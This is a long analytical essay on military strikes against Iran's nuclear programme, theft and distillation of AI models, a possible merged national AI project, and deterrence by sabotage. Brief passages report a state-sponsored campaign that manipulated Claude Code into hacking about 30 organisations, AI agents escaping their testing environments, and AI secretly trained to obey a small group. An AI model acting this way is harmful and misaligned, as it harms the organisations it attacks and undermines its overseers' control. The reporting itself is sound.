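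Officials disagreed immediately about how much the strikes had achieved. President Trump said they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities, but a US official told NPR that an intelligence assessment had found only "limited" damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow, according to Michigan Public (2025). A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated about two years. Israeli intelligence thought the strikes had damaged the sites but not destroyed the programme. Iran first called the damage "quite superficial", then "significant and serious".

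All of these people had reasons to favour one answer, and they were not always measuring the same thing. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant inside a mountain could take years, but making one bomb from surviving uranium needs only a much smaller plant, which Iran might be able to hide. Someone who expected Iran to rebuild fully would therefore predict a much longer delay than someone who expected it to rush to a single weapon.

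According to sources cited in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, US intelligence thought that before the June attack Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb, and that after it Iran would need nine to twelve. These ranges imply that the strikes added between three and nine months. But the estimates count from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so they do not predict when, or whether, it will have one.

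### The uranium that inspectors lost

The fate of Iran's enriched uranium matters at least as much as the damage to its buildings. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on the day the bombing began. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further to weapons grade, roughly 90 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 98 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, by the standard measure of enrichment effort, so Iran could do the rest with relatively few centrifuges.

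Because enriched uranium survived the strikes, Iran would no longer need its large enrichment plants to make its first few bombs. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon around it. The strikes also hit uranium-processing plants at Isfahan, and Israel killed scientists. These losses may have delayed a bomb more than the damage to the centrifuge halls did.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the 60 per cent uranium survived. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that his agency believed "a bit more than 200 kg" remained in tunnels at Isfahan and that some was still at Natanz. Two hundred kilograms would be enough for at least four bombs. In August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough for ten.

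Before the attacks, inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew them all by the end of June 2025 because of the danger, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran agreed in September to let inspections resume but cancelled the agreement in November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the country's uranium. By then inspectors had returned to some of the 13 unaffected sites but none of the seven affected ones, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

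Israel's attack deprived the outside world of information about Iran's nuclear programme, including a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the attack began. They have never seen it. According to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

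### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Satellite images in March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Another strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

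Trump had started the war partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but after two months US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine to twelve months to build one. Earlier strikes had already damaged the largest plants, and the remaining uranium was hard to reach. In July, American analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

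In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors visited Bushehr that month but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented their return.

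Some evidence indicated that the strikes had stopped the visible programme. Even Israel did not claim in October 2026 that Iran was enriching uranium. Grossi said that month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, that he had seen no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. But inspectors had been unable to check Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021, and the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges the country had or where they were. A small hidden plant might not show up in satellite images of the bombed sites.

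### Comparing the attacks

| Attack | Target | Damage | Estimated delay | What the attacked state did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peenemünde, 1943 | V-2 research centre and factory | Heavy damage to workshops and housing; main test stands survived | Four weeks to two months | Moved production into tunnels and many test launches to Poland |
| Osirak, 1981 | Reactor close to starting | Loss of the reactor; its fuel survived | Probably years for a plutonium bomb; disputed for any bomb | Began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
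| Al Kibar, 2007 | Secret reactor close to starting | Loss of the reactor | No firm estimate; no known attempt to resume | Cleared the site and denied that it had held a reactor |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment and uranium-processing plants | Loss of one enrichment plant and at least heavy damage to two others; some enriched uranium survived | A few months to two years; later US intelligence implies three to nine months | Restricted inspections and kept its remaining uranium |
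| Iran, 2026 | Several nuclear sites, including Natanz and Khondab | Further damage, severe at the heavy-water plant | No added delay in US estimates after two months | Refused access to the damaged sites until the war ends |

Five attacks are too few to support a general rule, and people on both sides of the argument tend to rely on Osirak. Kreps and Fuhrmann tried to correct this in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) by assessing the results of every attack they could identify. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

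The political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks had sometimes slowed a programme, but that the conditions that helped them succeed were often absent in newer cases. In *Attacking Iran won't stop nukes*, they therefore argued that force was "far less likely to delay proliferation" than supporters of bombing Iran acknowledged. American estimates since 2025 fit this prediction fairly well, since the most powerful conventional bombs in the US arsenal appear to have delayed Iran's programme by less than a year.

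As with sabotage, an attack causes the longest delay when the country cannot replace what it has lost. This is more likely early on, when it may have only one reactor and few trained people. Once it can mine, process and enrich uranium itself, it still has the skills to rebuild after a plant is destroyed. But early on, the government may not yet have decided to build a weapon, as in Iraq, and an attack may help persuade it to do so.

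An attack can also cause delay by frightening away foreign suppliers. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr during the 1980s, and the German company that had begun them refused to resume work while the war continued. Iran completed one reactor with Russian help, and it started up in 2011. Foreign suppliers matter much less to a country that can make most of its own equipment.

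Two biases affect this record in opposite directions. Governments tend to attack when they expect to do serious damage, so the attacks that took place probably worked better than the ones they rejected would have. But the record leaves out countries that never started a programme because they feared an attack. If there are many such countries, the threat of bombing may prevent more weapons than the record of actual bombings suggests.

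### Abandonment, rebuilding, burial and a larger budget

A government is most likely to abandon its programme when it has lost its only important facility, needs foreign help to build another and expects its rival to strike again. Syria met all three conditions. Assad had also never admitted to the project, which may have made it easier to drop without appearing to surrender. This would be harder for leaders who, like Iran's, have told the public that nuclear technology is a national right.

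Rebuilding is attractive when the damage is limited and the parts are easy to obtain. France repaired Osirak's core after the 1979 sabotage because it had the factories and wanted to complete the sale. After the air raid, Iraq needed a whole new reactor, and France was no longer willing to provide one. If a country is at war, its enemy can also watch the repairs from above and bomb the plant again when they are nearly complete.

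If repeated attacks are likely, a government may do better to disperse its facilities or put them underground. Suppose a surface plant takes one year to build and a buried one takes two, and that bombs cannot reach the buried plant. If the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the surface plant each time it nears completion, the government will need an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts, or two and a half years, so building underground is faster. If the chance is only 40 per cent, the average falls to about 1.7 years, and building on the surface is faster. The first attack can therefore slow a programme even if it does little damage, because it may persuade the government to expect more attacks and build underground.

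Iran put the Fordow plant inside a mountain before the country was attacked. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Another Iranian complex, at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, is thought to be about 100 metres underground. Analysts doubt that even the largest American bunker-busting bomb could completely destroy it, according to the Vietnamese outlet VTC News' *Mỹ đối mặt nguy cơ đóng cửa chính phủ* (2026). Iran says it does no nuclear work there. On 26 November, Trump said the United States would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain if it began a new campaign.

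Since December 2025, Iran has been building another underground complex at Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security found the speed of construction unusual, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026). The site might be for missiles, but the institute could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Without inspections, foreign governments have to guess its purpose, and Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that this uncertainty makes another attack more likely.

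Leaders are most likely to increase a programme's budget after an attack if it convinces them that they need the weapon and if they have the money and scientists to pursue it. Saddam had oil revenue, and the raid had not harmed his physicists. But spending more speeds up a programme only if it pays for work on the critical path. In Iraq, the extra money mainly turned an uncertain effort into a determined one. The effort grew tenfold, but Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, partly because it had to pursue a slow method in secret.

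## Theft from AI developers and whether a single project would be safer

Bombing a data centre might delay a country's next AI model, but it would not give the attacker a model of its own. A rival that wants one without doing all the work has to steal it, imitate it or hire the people who made it. American companies and officials have reported a growing number of such attempts since 2024. One possible response is to combine the leading companies' work in a single national project with government security, but that would also give thieves a more valuable target.

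### What a thief can take

China has many good AI researchers but too few advanced chips. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to a United Nations report cited by Mint. Smuggling closes only part of the gap. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston businessman pleaded guilty in 2025 to a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, while the largest American data centres have well over 100,000.

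The value of a theft to China therefore depends largely on how far it reduces the need for chips.

| What the thief takes | What it saves | What a rival short of chips still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All the computing that went into training that model | Chips to run many copies and to train a successor |
| Training methods and code | Failed experiments, and some computing on every later model | Chips for training |
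| Chip designs | Years of design work | Factories that can make the chips |
| Staff knowledge | Mistakes in applying everything else | Chips for training |
| Outputs used for distillation | Some of the research and data behind particular skills | A capable model of its own to improve |

Suppose an American company trains a model in 100 days on 100,000 chips. A Chinese company with a fifth as many chips, the ratio in the UN figures, would need 500 days even with the same methods. Stealing the weights would save the full 500 days, but the Chinese company could still run only a fifth as many copies of the model. Stealing a method that halves the computing needed would save 250 days, plus more time on every later model.

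The weights also don't show how the company produced them. To build the next model, a thief would need the methods and people who understood them. Much of what those people know is tacit, so it is easier to get by hiring them than by stealing it.

To distil a model, a company sends it large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a Chinese company distils an American model, American chips produce the answers, so the company gets some use from hardware it cannot legally buy. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it as well as ordinary training. Both can be true, since a distiller needs chips to train on the answers,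 but fewer than it would need to develop the same skills alone.

No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private), though a theft could have gone undetected. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual. According to CNN, Google's threat researchers said in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code.

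### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-tested evidence of AI theft comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, where defence lawyers could challenge it before a jury. Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors accused him of copying more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, a networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The software might have been the most useful to a Chinese company, since it could help the company get more out of whatever chips it had.

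Within weeks of the first copying, the Beijing start-up Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that described the company's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office. According to The Cipher Brief, Google did not detect unauthorised uploads until December 2023, about a year and a half after they began.

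In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown this, but he let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

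Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government-backed programme that recruits technical talent. The US Department of Justice said he wrote in it that he would help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. It also said he meant to assist two state-controlled organisations. But he applied in late 2023, months after copying the files, and the judge had to decide what he intended when he copied them. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria found no trial evidence tying Ding's associates in China to the state. The evidence of a private motive was much stronger. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June the judge had called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming".

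It is unclear whether the theft helped anyone in China. Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The theft convictions do not settle this, because copying a secret intending to profit from it is a crime even if the copy is never used. No public evidence shows that a Chinese company trained a model sooner because of Ding's files.

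Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than 12 months in prison, though each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing in it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Justice Department is appealing against the judge's dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), so a higher court may take a different view of Ding's intentions.

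### Distillation by Chinese companies

The most detailed evidence of distillation comes from the developers of the distilled models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

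| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and safe replies on politically sensitive subjects | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools and operating a computer | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
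| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools | Request data, network evidence and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. Outsiders can't check them without the account records, and Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain as ordinary use. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Also in February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

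The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they helped. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, it collected 300 million. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, so the exchanges would have added about 0.002 per cent and could not have replaced that basic training. But developers then refine a model on far smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. DeepSeek described using about 800,000 in one such stage of training R1, its best-known reasoning model. Answers from a stronger model could be valuable for refining a model in this way, and 150,000 good ones would be a substantial number.

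The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum on distillation. He said that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, but he did not name them. He also acknowledged that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times.

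In September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said that it saved money and significantly shortened development. ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that they also said it reduced the need for computing, electricity and basic research.

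The advisory is good evidence that the American government believes distillation is widespread, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies depend on it. The agencies inferred that dependence from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but not how good their models would have been without it. The Just Security article, written before the advisory, noted that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company.

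Some of the advisory's details also need explaining. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, whereas DeepSeek released R1 that January. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may account for some entries, but GPT-5 was not on sale during the stated period. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't disprove the main charge, but they make the advisory a less reliable guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

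The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller gains less. This resembles Gus Weiss's plan to let Soviet spies collect doctored technology. Altered answers could waste a distiller's time and money, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often used them. Honest users of those accounts face the stricter checks too.

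China rejects all of these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the American complaints about distillation a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and the foreign ministry said China's progress came from its own scientific strength. In October the commerce ministry said China's achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington's campaign reveals its unease about China's advances, especially in open models. American officials may well be uneasy, but that does not explain the account records that Anthropic describes, which the Chinese statements don't address.

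### Company conduct and state direction

Most of the public evidence is about what companies and individuals did. In the 1980s the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission sent spies written orders for particular machines and documents. Nobody has published similar government orders for AI distillation. The three US agencies say only that the Chinese companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and a government can know about something without having ordered it. The companies also have enough commercial reason to do it without orders, since they want to sell good models and cannot buy enough chips.

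The evidence of state involvement is better in some related cases. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into doing most of the hacking. The case shows that a state can benefit from a rival's AI model without stealing it. Mint reported that a year later MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that a Chinese research institute was funding British academic work on AI and passing the results to China's main spy agency. China has long denied such accusations and says it is a victim of American spying.

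State direction matters for a prosecution, as Ding's case showed, and for deciding whom to retaliate against. But the Chinese state might benefit from distillation it did not order. The Just Security article argues that a few companies extract capabilities from American models, other companies learn from what those few publish, and the results then reach the Chinese armed forces, which the government encourages to share technology with civilian industry. This is plausible, particularly since anyone can download an open model, but there is little public evidence that the results reach the armed forces.

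It is also unclear how far the law treats distillation as theft. A company that uses false accounts breaks the developer's terms of use, which is normally a matter for a civil court. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for distillation that "cross[es] the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not. The sanctions of October 2026 targeted firms linked to Ding rather than the companies named in the advisory.

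### How much time stolen weights could save

Good open models limit how much time a thief can save by stealing closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A rival that stole nothing could therefore expect to download a roughly comparable model, free and legally, about four months after a closed one appeared.

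Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January and a comparable open model appears on 1 May. Stealing the closed model's weights on release day would give a rival state that capability four months early. Stealing them on 1 March would give it two months, and stealing them the previous 1 October, while the company was still testing the model, would give it seven. The most valuable weights to steal are therefore those of unreleased models, which outsiders may not know exist.

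The four-month figure is an average, and the lag may be quite different for particular abilities. For example, an open model may match a closed one on standard tests but be much worse at finding flaws in software. An intelligence agency that wanted that ability might have to wait far longer than four months for an open model to have it. But some of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which may have better unreleased ones. If so, stealing an American model would save those companies less time than the average suggests.

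Distillation may also help explain why the lag is so short. Several of the companies named in the advisory publish open models, so the measured lag already reflects any help they got from American models' answers. If the lag would have been eight months without distillation, then distillation has saved them four, and stealing weights outright would save at most another four on released models. If distillation contributed little, most of the catching up was their own work. The available evidence is not enough to tell which is true.

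### How far the United States has consolidated

The United States has moved towards protecting its AI companies together but has not merged them. Congress has not created the "Manhattan Project-like program" that its advisory commission recommended in 2024, and the Genesis Mission divides its money among hundreds of research projects. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect it from foreign theft. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling or changing AI systems the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. That gives the state some control over how companies support their products, but the companies still decide what to build.

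The Super Intelligence Force has even less authority over development. It has no budget or legal powers of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. According to Hindustan Times, the force's reported charter includes studying whether to require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government. With such a rule, officials would know more about attempted theft.

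Engadget reports that two officials under the attorney general lead the Justice Department's task force, which will work with Clayton. As of early November, none of these measures had given the companies a shared budget, direction or security system.

The companies share some information about attacks through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about competition law limits what they tell one another. The April memorandum promised to help them coordinate. A bill in Congress would create a confidential channel between the companies and the government and a public list of foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models, and would authorise sanctions against those organisations. A merged project would not need such a channel for its own staff, but Congress could provide one without a merger by changing the law.

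### RAND's security levels

How well a project needs to protect its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND researchers proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | What such an attacker might commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, and up to $1,000 |
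| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | About ten experts for several months, and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | About 100 experts for a year, and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts for several years, and up to $1 billion |

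An attacker might spend a hundred times more at level 5 than at level 4. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. When Anthropic introduced stronger security for its most capable models in May 2025, it said the measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

These levels help to explain why consolidation could improve security and still leave it inadequate. A foreign intelligence service might treat each of several competing companies as a routine target, in which case level 4 would be enough to keep it out. If the government merged those companies into a project it openly described as decisive, the service might make that project a top priority, and the project would then need level 5. Even if the merger raised security from level 3 to level 4, the weights would be no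 safer from that service.

### The case for and against one project

Supporters of a single project argue that private companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, made this case in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which found serious weaknesses in the security of AI laboratories and data centres. It argued that a national project would have to build in protection from the start because adding it later might be impractical. The government can investigate staff, share secret intelligence about threats and hunt for foreign agents, which is difficult or impossible for a company. It can also pay for security that customers will not fund.

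Forethought agrees that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal. It argues that criminals and weaker states might lack the skill to break in, but that China has the skill and would have a stronger reason to use it against a national project. Merging the companies is therefore more likely to keep advanced AI away from weaker attackers than from China.

In the earlier example, three companies that each faced a 10 per cent chance of theft had a 27 per cent chance of at least one theft between them. Suppose that merging them into one project with government protection cuts the chance of success to 4 per cent per attempt. China would then need about eight separate attempts, rather than three, to have the same 27 per cent chance. If the merger led China to make twice as many attempts as before, the project would still be safer than the three companies.

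But the fair comparison is with separate companies that also receive government help. Forethought suggests that Washington could provide strong security to these companies or require it by law. If this cut the chance of theft to 6 per cent at each of the three, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 17 per cent without a merger. Five attempts on the merged project would give the rival a slightly higher chance, about 18 per cent. A successful thief would probably also get more from the merged project, since it would hold the best methods of all three companies.

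Government protection can fail as well. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its guards and censors. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personal records of more than 20 million people from the agency that handled its background checks. In 2016 an anonymous group began publishing hacking tools it had taken from the National Security Agency, one of the three agencies now advising AI companies on security. These failures are a reason not to assume that a state project would reach level 5, though they don't show that companies would do better.

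A single project would have a clearer advantage against distillation, because a government that does not need to sell its model can refuse to let the public use it. Foreigners could then no longer query the model through false accounts. Everyone else would lose access too, and Forethought expects the public to get much less access to advanced AI without competing companies to sell it. Forethought suggests that the project could let many companies sell versions of its models, but this would make distillation possible again.

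Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power within the country and raise the risk of a coup. Competing companies employ experts with the skill and incentive to expose misconduct at rival companies. With only one project, a small group might more easily train the AI to secretly obey it, and few outsiders could detect this. Forethought also thinks that promises to limit the project's power would be easy to break once it had outgrown its competitors. It considers centralisation "probably net bad", but is very unsure.

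Employees of separate AI companies can compare systems and notice when something is wrong with one of them, whether a foreign agent or a colleague caused it. A merged project could recreate some of this by giving independent teams access to its models, but each extra team adds people whom a spy might recruit. And if all the work depends on one set of buildings and suppliers, a saboteur has a single point of failure to attack.

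The security argument alone does not justify a merger. Companies need state help against state attackers, but the government could give much of that help to separate companies. A merger would be easier to justify if the government could not enforce the same standards at several companies, or if it wanted to keep the most capable models from the public for other reasons.

### The cost of strict security

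Strict security slows AI research even if no one attacks the project. One useful precaution is to limit how quickly data can leave a data centre. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about one terabyte at one byte each. Copying it at 100 kilobytes a second would take about 116 days, which gives guards time to notice. But a company that sends 400 bytes of text a second to each of a million simultaneous users has to let out 400 megabytes a second. At that rate, a copy of the model could leave in about 42 minutes. A company can therefore protect its weights much more easily in a research laboratory than in a service open to the public.

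Researchers also lose time when they cannot talk freely, as scientists on the Manhattan Project complained. AI researchers need to know what others have tried, because hearing about one team's failed experiment can save another team weeks. If a project puts its work on isolated computers, researchers may lose easy access to outside software and to colleagues in universities. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive, though pooling the companies' chips could make up for some of this.

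Hiring would probably suffer most. Background checks can take many months, and some of the best candidates would be unwilling to wait or to give up publishing their work. Many others are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get an American security clearance. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, found that about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. A rule excluding Chinese citizens would have kept Ding away from Google's files, but it would also exclude many honest people whose skills the project needed.

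Some of those people might then work for the rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military research during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist, which he denied, and it prevented him from leaving the country until 1955. He then went to China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

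## Threats to sabotage AI projects

A government that cannot match a rival's AI project through theft or its own work may try to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that the great powers would do this, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to become the only one with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

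### Why rivals would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument from the fear that a rival's AI project will succeed. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even learn to disarm a nuclear power. They compare this to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. They expect the decisive jump to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

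A recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its recursion begins, and its research then goes ten times as fast. Three months later, it has done another 30 months' worth of work, while its rival has only reached the point where the leader was when the recursion began. Because of the commitment problem, the rival could not rely on the leader's promise not to abuse this advantage.

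Rivals would also fear that the project could lose control of a superintelligence, which could endanger every country. Even a government that trusts the leader's intentions would therefore have a reason to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that allies would worry about this too.

The next premise is that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project against all of these threats would take so much time and effort that the project would become much less competitive.

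*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A rival would begin by spying, then tamper covertly with the project, as Stuxnet did with Iran's centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to stop before the conflict reaches missile strikes.

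Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose the "Manhattan Project" for AI that an advisory commission recommended to Congress in 2024. In their view, the plan assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, without trying to prevent either. Their reasoning also applies to a private company that gets far enough ahead, but a consolidated programme with that name would make the government's aim much harder to deny.

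The paper predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone approves, and it recommends that governments make these threats more orderly. They could discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities, and eventually allow inspections.

### How likely the prediction is

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three premises:

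| Premise | His probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Even superintelligence may be unable to disarm every Chinese nuclear weapon |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up anyway |
| If both hold, the United States backs down | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected sites |

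Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that such pressures slow AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also gives in. His probabilities are one researcher's judgements about events with no precedent, so the difference between the two figures matters less than what each premise depends on.

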